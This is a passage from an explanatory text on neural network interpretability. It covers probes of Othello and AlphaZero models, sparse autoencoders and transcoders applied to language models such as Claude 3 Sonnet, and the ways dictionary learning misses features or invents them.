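*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the result as gravitational forces failing to emerge in the model's internal representations, and investigates why. The original experiment tested how the model behaved after further training and didn't examine those representations directly. It shows that the model didn't readily use Newton's quantities for a new task, but something in the model's activations may still have corresponded to them.

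### Reading and editing an Othello board

However, an experiment with the board game Othello provides evidence that a network can use human concepts. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, they could tell from its activations which squares were empty and which had a black or white disc. When they edited the activations to change the disc on a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board. So the board state represented in the activations affected the output.

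Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes recovered the board from the model's activations much better when trained to detect "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Because the players take turns, a black disc switches between "mine" and "theirs" after every ordinary move. If an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", a black disc gives 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. That activation alone is almost useless to a linear probe for "black", but it is enough for a probe for "mine" to be right every time.

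These results depend on the training games. Vafa and colleagues applied their 2024 tests to two of Li and colleagues' models, which had received similar scores on older tests. The model trained on artificial games did well, and it still played near-perfect games after detours. The one trained on championship games usually failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent.

Even a model that uses the board to choose moves may not use it for other tasks. In the 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues took models that predicted Othello moves and trained them further to output the whole board. The predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. This makes sense because the original training rewarded only predicting the next move, a task that hardly requires distinguishing between boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues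 also cite an analysis that found "bags of heuristics" inside a model trained on Othello, rather than one coherent model of the game.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

A network may also use concepts that people don't have yet. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only directions that they could use to teach another network and that matched AlphaZero's games better than human games.

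They then tested whether four top grandmasters could learn these ideas. The players first tried puzzles that illustrated the ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles. This is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample, and practice with this kind of puzzle may account for some of the improvement.

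### Telling the cases apart

The Othello board is a human concept, but the network encodes it in an unfamiliar way. Because people already know what a board is, they need only find the encoding and confirm it by editing the activations. A probe trained to detect "black" can fail because the network encodes "mine" instead.

AlphaZero uses concepts that people lacked but could learn. Probes for known concepts would miss them, because a probe needs labelled examples and nobody can label examples of a concept they don't have. Researchers instead have to find a candidate concept in the network and check whether people who study it can predict the network's choices on new inputs.

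The corner in which a star appears is a cue tied to the dataset. Such a cue may be easy to describe, like this one, or too faint to see. To detect it, someone has to collect or construct examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer, which is difficult if nobody suspects the cue.

The non-robust cues in photographs predict the class of new images, and networks with different architectures can learn them, so they are not quirks of a single network. But the new images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the cues might depend on how those photographs were collected and processed. They might also be real properties of animals and vehicles that people could learn to recognise with the right instruments.

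## What dictionary learning recovers from activations

A probe can only test for concepts that someone has already thought of. Rai and colleagues call such a test a targeted feature study. In an open-ended feature study, researchers instead try to list everything a layer encodes, including things nobody expected. They first collect evidence about each part of the layer, such as the passages of text that activate it most. Then a person or a language model examines the evidence and proposes a label for that part.

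This works badly when the parts are neurons, because the evidence for a polysemantic neuron is a mix of unrelated passages. Multiplying a layer's activations by the network's final matrix gives another kind of evidence, the next tokens that those activations favour. But this finds only features that directly affect the next token. In Rai and colleagues' example, a model completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food". The model may have encoded that "nourriture" is French, but the list of favoured tokens is unlikely to show this.

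Dictionary learning rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a large set of directions, usually with a small network called a sparse autoencoder. Researchers then try to label those directions instead of the neurons.

Rai and colleagues judge the results by interpretability, meaning how easily a person can understand a label, and faithfulness, meaning whether the feature really exists in the network. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has a list of the true features, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as how accurately the dictionary reproduces the activations, or whether changing one of its units changes the output as expected from its label.

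### Why sparsity makes the problem solvable

Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f1(x) d1 + f2(x) d2 + ...

where b is a constant vector, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f(x) is a number that is zero or positive. The directions make up the dictionary. Each direction and its number belong to one latent. Bricken and colleagues call the latents "features", but a latent is only a candidate for a feature that the network uses.

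There are more latents than neurons, so even if we know all the directions, many different sums give the same activations. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All of these combinations reproduce the activations (0.6, 0.8) exactly:

| First latent | Second latent | Third latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
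| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The activations alone don't determine which combination is right. But if each feature is present in only 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given feature is about 100 times more likely to be active alone than together with a second one. The last row is therefore the best guess, though it could be wrong, since the first two features will occasionally be active together in exactly these proportions.

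This is the compressed sensing problem from earlier, with the extra difficulty that the directions are unknown too. Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A sparse autoencoder approximates the answer in a single step:

f = ReLU(We(x − bd) + be)

Here We is a matrix, and bd and be are lists of constants. This part is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Wd f + bd, where the columns of Wd are the directions and bd is the b of the first formula. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower

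loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + ...)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activation of the latents, with strength λ. In the example, all three combinations have zero error, so the last one has the lowest loss because its total activation is smallest. The directions must have length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

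An encoder for the example could have the rows (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (2.5, 2.5) in We, with biases 0, 0 and −2.5. Given (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.6, 0.8), it activates only the first, second or third latent respectively, with a value of 1. Its first row is tilted from the first direction, (1, 0), away from the third, so that the third feature doesn't activate the first latent. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained autoencoders, where latents with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted apart.

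The one-step method can miss weak features. With this encoder, the third feature at half strength gives (0.3, 0.4), which activates no latent. The penalty also makes the latents' values too small. If a single latent should have the value t, the loss is lowest at t − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 a value of 1 shrinks to 0.9 and anything below 0.1 becomes 0. Rai and colleagues describe later designs that avoid this shrinkage, including one that drops the penalty and keeps only the K most active latents.

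Bricken and colleagues also tried more powerful algorithms but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle far more data. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot use. The autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at picking out a feature.

### Following one latent

They decomposed the one-layer transformer with 512 neurons described earlier, which they had trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained autoencoders on about 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. In that dictionary, 168 latents were never active in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers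 excluded both groups from their statistics, which describe the remaining 3,636 latents.

One latent responds to Arabic script, which is also used for Farsi and Urdu. This label is easy to check because a computer can recognise the characters. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The label therefore fits strong activations much better than weak ones. The weak activations may come from interference, related features or a slightly inaccurate direction.

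The latent misses some Arabic text, which a high share doesn't rule out. It was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent was active. Many Arabic characters are split into two tokens, and the latent is usually active only on the last one. Over 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with a score for Arabic script. "Arabic script" is thus a good description of when the latent is active, but Arabic script in this network involves several latents.

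Inspecting neurons would not have revealed this latent. Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 passages that most strongly activate each neuron and found Arabic in only one passage, for a single neuron. The neuron that best matches the latent's activation responds to a mixture of non-English languages, only a tiny part of which is Arabic. The latent's three largest coefficients are all negative, so its most noticeable effect is to make three neurons less active, which a search for neurons that are highly active on Arabic would miss.

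To test the latent's effect on the output, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the MLP activations and ran the rest of the network. In a short Arabic passage, this made every token in Arabic script less likely and a full stop more likely. They also gave the network the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue in an obvious way, and held the latent at its highest observed value. They report that text generated with latents held this way matches their interpretations of those latents.

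These interventions are the best evidence that the latent is more than a pattern in the data. The autoencoder was trained only on activations, with no information about how the network uses them. If the direction merely reflected which texts resemble each other, there would be no particular reason to expect it to make Arabic tokens more likely.

The Arabic latent in the first network had a correlation of 0.91 with the similar latent in the second, so it is not an accident of one training run. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both networks had the same architecture and training text, so this result is only weak evidence about how different models compare.

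### What else the dictionaries contain

The Arabic latent is not typical. Bricken and colleagues chose it, along with latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, because a simple program can tell whether each label applies. There is also a latent for text about fantasy games, but they could not have written a simple program to identify such text.

Many latents respond to a particular word in a particular context. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different kinds of text. If the network encoded "the" and "physics" separately, it would have to add the predictions for words that follow "the" to those for words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics text can predict phrases such as "the Lagrangian" more sharply. This may partly explain why the latents are so specific, although the sparsity penalty may also favour one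 specific latent over two general ones.

Some latents form loops through the text the network generates. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one latent is active on the capital letters and another on the underscores. Each raises the probability that the next token will activate the other.

The dictionaries also contained features that nobody had been looking for. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three features for base64. One was mostly active on letters and another on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule, but turned out to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which look random to a person.

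### How readable is a typical latent?

To check whether the chosen examples were representative, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He interpreted each one, then scored how confident he was in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. He scored 412 ranges of activation from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the latents' ranges and 0 for the neurons', where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

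The difference is so large that a few doubtful ratings wouldn't matter, and the blinding is a strength. The ranges also ran from weak to strong activations, so a neuron that looks monosemantic only in its top examples would not have scored well throughout. But one person, who worked on the project, gave all the ratings. The score also measures how convincing an interpretation is to someone looking at examples, not how often it correctly predicts new cases.

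In an automated test, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each latent from up to 49 examples. Then, in a fresh conversation, it used only that explanation to predict the latent's activations on up to 60 new passages of nine tokens each. Its predictions correlated better with the true activations for latents than for neurons.

In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a latent or neuron would make a given token more likely. Half the tokens were among those it boosted most, and the rest were random. Claude was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge would get the same scores by knowing the answer for 48% and 16% of the tokens, respectively, and guessing the rest. So the explanations carry information about effects on the output, but they leave a lot unexplained even for latents.

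The first test is also easier than one on ordinary text would be, because half of its passages came from across the latent's activation range, whereas most latents are inactive on nearly all text. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and its explanation wrongly predicts activity on one token in 1,000, there are about ten false positives for every real activation. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the scores to reflect how often each case occurs, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. They argue that the reweighted score is too harsh, since it favours explanations that almost always predict inactivity. Still, an explanation that is good enough to recognise a latent's typical examples can be poor at detecting when the latent is active in ordinary text.

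The most useful control was a copy of the network with the weights within each matrix randomly shuffled, which erased everything the network had learned. The latents of a dictionary trained on this copy got a higher median score on the first automated test than those of a dictionary trained on the real network.

Many of the shuffled network's latents scored well because they respond to one particular token, such as "file" or "nature". Different tokens still produce different activations after shuffling, so the autoencoder can pick them out, and an explanation like "active on the word file" is very easy to test. The remaining latents scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. On the output test, the shuffled network's latents scored 50%, the same as guessing, and human raters also favoured the real network.

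A good score for predicting activations doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because the activations may only reflect which words are in the text. Stronger evidence is a feature whose input description goes beyond single tokens and whose effect on the output fits that description.

### How much of the layer the latents reproduce

Even if every latent had a perfect label, the dictionary might cover only a small part of what the layer does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and calculated

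share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss without the MLP − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3, and it rises to 4 when all MLP activations are set to zero. If the loss is 3.21 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, the dictionary recovers 79% of the layer's benefit. The dictionary with 4,096 latents recovered 79%, and the largest, with 131,072, recovered 94.5%.

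These percentages overstate the quality of the reconstruction. Setting the activations to zero damages a network that has learned to rely on them, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. The researchers call the figure an overestimate, and mention informal experiments in which a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP reached similarly high percentages. The first part of the loss is also the easiest to recover, because common features account for most of it. Each further percentage point probably requires many more latents for increasingly rare features.

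The measure also doesn't show whether anyone understands the latents. A dictionary of meaningless directions would score 100% if it reproduced the activations perfectly. We can't multiply the 79% by the share of latents with good labels to find how much of the layer people understand, because some latents matter far more than others. Replacing each latent's activations with those its explanation predicts, then measuring the loss again, would test the labels and the coverage together. The researchers estimated that doing this for 100,000 latents would cost at least $12,500 at 2023 prices for a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

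### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer network is an easy case, because its MLP activations affect the output almost directly. In a parallel study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) decomposed the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small public models with several layers. Using an automated score like the first one above, they compared the latents with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by PCA and ICA, two older statistical methods. The latents scored far higher than these alternatives in early layers. By layer 4 of the smaller model they scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than any of the alternatives.

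The decline could mean that autoencoders work less well in late layers. It could also result from a flaw in the test, which is based only on the inputs that activate a feature, while late features are often easier to describe by their effect on the output. One latent that Cunningham and colleagues examined by hand is active on apostrophes, and deleting it mainly makes "s" less likely as the next token.

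They also listed the first five latents in one dictionary, in arbitrary order, which gives a fairer impression than chosen examples:

| GPT-4's description, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, with weaker activity on names and some nouns | 0.57 |
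| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The second description is useless, and the fourth has the highest score but seems to describe a polysemantic latent.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

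Some of the latents are much more abstract than anything in the one-layer network. One responds to errors in computer code. It is active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responds to division by zero. When the researchers set it to a high value on correct code, the model produced a false error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on code with an error, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the error. Both effects fit the latent's label, which the researchers had chosen without using these results.

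Another latent responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it is weaker evidence about the latent's ordinary role, because no normal input would activate it so strongly.

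Latents can also reveal intermediate steps. The researchers gave the model the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and compared the continuations "sad" and "happy". The two latents that contributed most to "sad" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The latents with the highest average activity were less informative, since they included one for the word "alone" and one for "be" in phrases like "want to be".

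As in the smaller network, few latents correspond to neurons. For 82% of the latents sampled from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. Random latents also scored better than random neurons on the automated tests. In a few cases, the researchers built probes for the same concepts by subtracting the activations for negative examples from those for positive ones. They couldn't interpret the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. These probes used only a handful of examples, so this isn't a fair test of probing in general.

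The dictionaries are far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept has its own latent depends largely on how common it is in the training text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion latents in use. A dictionary may still represent a concept without a dedicated latent, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Templeton and colleagues suspect that they found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model has, and that finding them all with their method would take much more computation than training the model did.

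### Imitating the computation

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations at one point in the network, so it doesn't explain how the network got from one set of latents to the next. A transcoder is a similar small network with a different target. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce the layer's output, again through a wide set of latents of which few are active at once:

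loss = average of ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + ...)

Here x is the layer's input and T(x) is the transcoder's output. Some versions enforce sparsity in other ways.

The distance network with two useless neurons shows how autoencoders and transcoders differ. For the input (5, 2), its four neurons have activations 3, 0, 7 and 7, and the last two cancel in the output. An autoencoder trained on these activations has to reproduce both sevens and would probably use a latent to do so. A transcoder only has to turn (5, 2) into 3, so it can leave out the useless pair.

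Transcoders also make connections between layers easier to follow. With autoencoders, the route from a latent before an MLP to a latent after it passes through all the layer's neurons, and each neuron's effect depends on what else is active. A transcoder replaces those neurons with latents that each add a fixed direction to the residual stream. A latent in a later transcoder measures the stream along another fixed direction. Apart from normalisation and any attention in between, the direct connection between the two latents is the dot product of these directions, like the virtual weights described earlier. The interference weights remain, as the study of a tiny language model showed.

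A transcoder learns only from a layer's inputs and outputs. Because networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, a transcoder may reproduce the layer's outputs by steps that the layer doesn't use. An autoencoder is at least trained to reconstruct the activations that the layer produced.

A second problem affects both methods but is worse for transcoders. A language model's loss doesn't depend on which layer computes a feature, so several layers may each compute part of it. A transcoder for one layer captures only that layer's part. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it sums the contributions of all earlier layers. Rai and colleagues describe another option, an autoencoder whose training compares the model's final predictions with and without the reconstruction. This favours latents that affect the output over those that only help reproduce activations.

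### The same activations in another code

Dictionary learning doesn't change the network. The Arabic latent is a weighted sum of the same 512 activations that couldn't be interpreted neuron by neuron, followed by a bias and a ReLU. Such a simple calculation couldn't have picked out Arabic script unless the layer already encoded it in an orderly way, and the interventions show that the network uses that information. So for the features that dictionaries recover, much of the difficulty of interpreting the neurons comes from how the network encodes those features.

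Most latents also involve many neurons. In a replication on another one-layer model, summarised alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found that about 4% of the latents' directions were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons, while the other 92% involved many. He too found that a significant fraction of the latents were interpretable, but more than half belonged to a group he couldn't interpret, whose members were very rarely active and had nearly identical encoder weights.

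Dictionary learning makes activations easier to read, but the dictionary can be much larger than the layer it describes. The MLP in Bricken and colleagues' network has 131,072 weights. A dictionary with 4,096 latents has 1,024 weights per latent, or about 4.2 million in total. That is 32 times as many as the MLP, and the largest dictionary has about 1,000 times as many. A reader needs only the few latents that are active on a given token, so the extra size is manageable in practice. The larger size still fits the earlier point that a compressed description can be harder to understand. Bricken and colleagues first hoped to choose the dictionary that gave the shortest total description of the activations, but they gave up on this because shorter descriptions were not generally more interpretable, and some of the shortest used hundreds of latents per token.

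## What dictionary learning misses or invents

A dictionary can leave out features that the network uses, and it can contain latents that match nothing in the network. Training may not reveal either error, because a misleading dictionary can score better on the training objective than an accurate one.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, showed this with artificial data. Each data point has 100 coordinates and belongs to one of two equally common clusters, centred on μ and −μ, with μ of length 2. Every coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A reader would want a dictionary with two latents, one for each cluster. But at every strength of the sparsity penalty they tried, the best such dictionary had a higher loss than a dictionary of 1,000 latents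 whose directions were drawn at random from the same distribution as the data.

The random dictionary does better because most of each data point is noise. A point's squared length averages 104, with 4 from the cluster centre and 100 from the noise. Two latents along μ and −μ can reproduce only the part of each point that lies on that line, about 5 of the 104, even if they identify the clusters perfectly. Among 1,000 random latents, some will point roughly the same way as a particular point's noise, so together they can reproduce more of it. Real activations may not contain this much noise, so the example proves that the objective can favour many meaningless latents over two meaningful ones, but not that this is common in language models.

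Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. One attention head encodes which of the two names came first. Autoencoders trained on this head's activations regularly split that two-valued property into ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no apparent theme. The latents were more similar across random seeds and training sets than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just an accident of one training run.

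Splitting can also be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, had one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". Anyone who wants to detect both can combine the two latents. To find such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on the single best latent for a concept and then on the best two. If adding the second latent makes the classifier much better, the dictionary has probably split the concept.

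### Latents with exceptions

A latent can also look right and yet fail to respond to part of its concept. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it happens when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the token "short" always starts with S. Suppose a layer encodes "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1), so that "sun" gives the activations (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). Two dictionaries reproduce both exactly:

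| Dictionary | Directions | Latents for "sun" | Latents for "short" | Total for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbing | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary has the lower loss because it reconstructs just as well with less total activation. But its first latent now means "starts with S, unless the word is short", and its second latent also encodes "starts with S" in that case.

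In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues trained, the broader feature was active on 25% of inputs and the narrower one on 5%. At those frequencies, the average total activation is 0.30 for the readable dictionary and 0.27 for the absorbing one, and the autoencoder learned the absorbing one. When the narrower feature could also occur alone, the autoencoder recovered both features correctly, as expected, because the absorbing dictionary can't reproduce the narrower feature alone exactly without a negative activation.

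The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent in an early layer seemed to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1 (a high score requires few false alarms and few missed cases). Yet it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "starts with S", with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active as the main latent, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Deleting it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the part of it along the "starts with S" direction.

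Absorption occurred in every dictionary tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. No dictionary's first-letter latents were as accurate as ordinary linear probes. When few latents were active at once, the first-letter latents rarely gave false alarms but missed many tokens, and the reverse was true when many were active.

This matters most when someone wants to detect every case of something, such as deception. The passages that most strongly activate an absorbed latent all fit its label, so they don't reveal the exceptions. Other latents still carry that information, so a detector that combines several latents can recover some of the missed cases if someone knows to look for them.

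Making the dictionary smaller isn't a reliable fix. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes how narrow autoencoders mix correlated features in one latent. Matryoshka autoencoders instead train nested dictionaries. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations by itself, so it needs the broad features. This reduces absorption but does not eliminate it.

### Different dictionaries for the same activations

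*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tested whether a larger dictionary contains the latents of a smaller one plus some new ones, as it should if dictionary learning simply uncovered a network's features. The test was to move latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others could only replace latents it already had.

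A second test examined whether latents are basic units. Leask trained a sparse autoencoder on the directions of another dictionary's latents, treating each direction as an activation vector. Many latents were combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. A latent for Einstein, for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Making the dictionary larger therefore fills gaps but also replaces general latents with specific combinations of them.

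Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with 131,000 latents had only about 30% of their latents in common.

One likely reason separate runs learn different directions is that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately before its directions have moved far. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder that explained 80% of the variance in the activations after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. If many starting points lead to a good reconstruction, the objective does little to make separate runs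 agree.

Latents can be meaningful even when they don't appear in every dictionary. "Einstein" and the combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" can both be correct descriptions, just as more than one circuit can account for the same small network. If changing a latent has the predicted effect on the output, that result remains valid when another dictionary lacks the latent. But because dictionaries differ, we can't treat one as the list of a network's features, or count its latents to find out how many features there are.

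### Coherent examples from random directions

People can also see meaning in dictionary features that have none. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons and random directions in BERT, an older Google language model. For both, the sentences often had a clear theme, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one.

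Suppose a layer has two neurons. Sentences about sport have activations near (3, 1), and sentences about law have activations near (1, 3). Along the arbitrary direction (0.8, 0.6), sport scores about 3.0 and law about 2.6. If individual sentences vary by about 0.1 and there are 1,000 of each kind, the 20 highest-scoring sentences will almost certainly all be about sport. Someone reading only those 20 would call this a sport direction, although it responds nearly as strongly to law. In a dataset without sport, the same direction would seem to be about law.

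Showing raters weaker activations as well as the strongest ones helps expose this illusion, but it doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) fitted dictionaries to networks that had not been trained. On automated tests, the resulting latents were about as interpretable as latents from trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar problem with their shuffled network.

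### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and instead restricted the dictionary's training in three controls. The first fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The second let the directions change but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained the directions and the activation thresholds.

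They applied these controls to a layer of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. For one common type of autoencoder, the results were:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
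| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test uses the one latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other text. Guessing would score 0.5. With tens of thousands of latents, one is likely to correlate with the concept by chance, which probably explains much of the random dictionaries' success. The goal of the editing test is to change one fact about a subject and leave others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

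The dictionary whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. The score is how often a language model correctly predicted, from a description of a latent, whether a passage activated that latent. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

The results are a serious problem for the tests, but they don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones, because no single control matches the trained dictionary on every test. The control with fixed directions comes closest on detection but does badly at editing, where the closest control is one whose directions can move.

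Those directions can also move further than "near random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to it. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried limits of 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.95, a direction could reach a similarity of at most 0.31 to such a feature, yet detection stayed at 0.64 and editing at 0.68.

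Latents with random directions can be interpretable because their encoders are fully trained and the interpretability test depends only on when a latent is active. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore reflects what the encoder has learned, but a good score doesn't establish that the latent's direction is right.

### Which tests tell them apart?

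Explained variance separated the trained dictionaries from the controls most consistently. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across two language models, and the trained dictionary explained significantly more variance in all 30. It was significantly better at detection in 21 and at editing in 20. Some of the editing comparisons are weak evidence, because even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 in two of the three layers. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5.

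Explained variance can be high even when the latents are wrong. The same researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one of the three found only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, found 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

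On artificial data in which some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK had no comparable advantage over its random controls on Gemma's activations, so its success may depend on how simple the artificial data were.

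Makelov and colleagues had earlier used a stricter editing test that limited how many latents could change. Without a limit, an edit could succeed with any dictionary by replacing nearly all of the activation. Dictionaries trained on sentences from the Mary-and-John task did much better on this test than controls with fixed random directions, but those trained on general web text did only about as well as the controls and often needed 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect.

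Convincing evidence for a latent must therefore show that the latent outperforms a random control on the same test and meets the earlier requirements for its description and its effect on the output.

### Small signals with large effects

Squared error favours large signals. If a feature's activation is half as large as another's, leaving it out costs only a quarter as much.

Makelov and colleagues found that a stronger signal could hide a weaker one from autoencoders trained on the head of GPT-2 small that encodes name order. The head carries information about both people in the sentence, and removing either name's signal changes the model's prediction by a similar amount. But the signal for the name that the model should output is slightly larger. The autoencoders learned latents for almost all 216 possible names in that role, but for at most 22 in the other. Larger dictionaries and longer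 training didn't help, but when the researchers reduced the stronger signal, more latents for the weaker one appeared.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a more extreme mismatch between size and effect, in which a component with only 6 to 7% of a concept's variance carried most of the effect they tested. This is possible because later layers can give a small component large weights. Suppose one component has 94% of a concept's variance and another has 6%, so their typical sizes are in the ratio 9.7 to 2.4. If later layers multiply the larger one by 0.1 and the smaller one by 1, their effects are in the ratio 0.97 to 2.4, and the smaller one accounts for about 70% of the total.

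A dictionary that explained 85% of the variance could miss such a component entirely. A researcher might then find a latent that is reliably active on the concept, change it, see little effect, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept. One remedy is to train the autoencoder on the model's final predictions as well, as described earlier.

### What is in the remainder?

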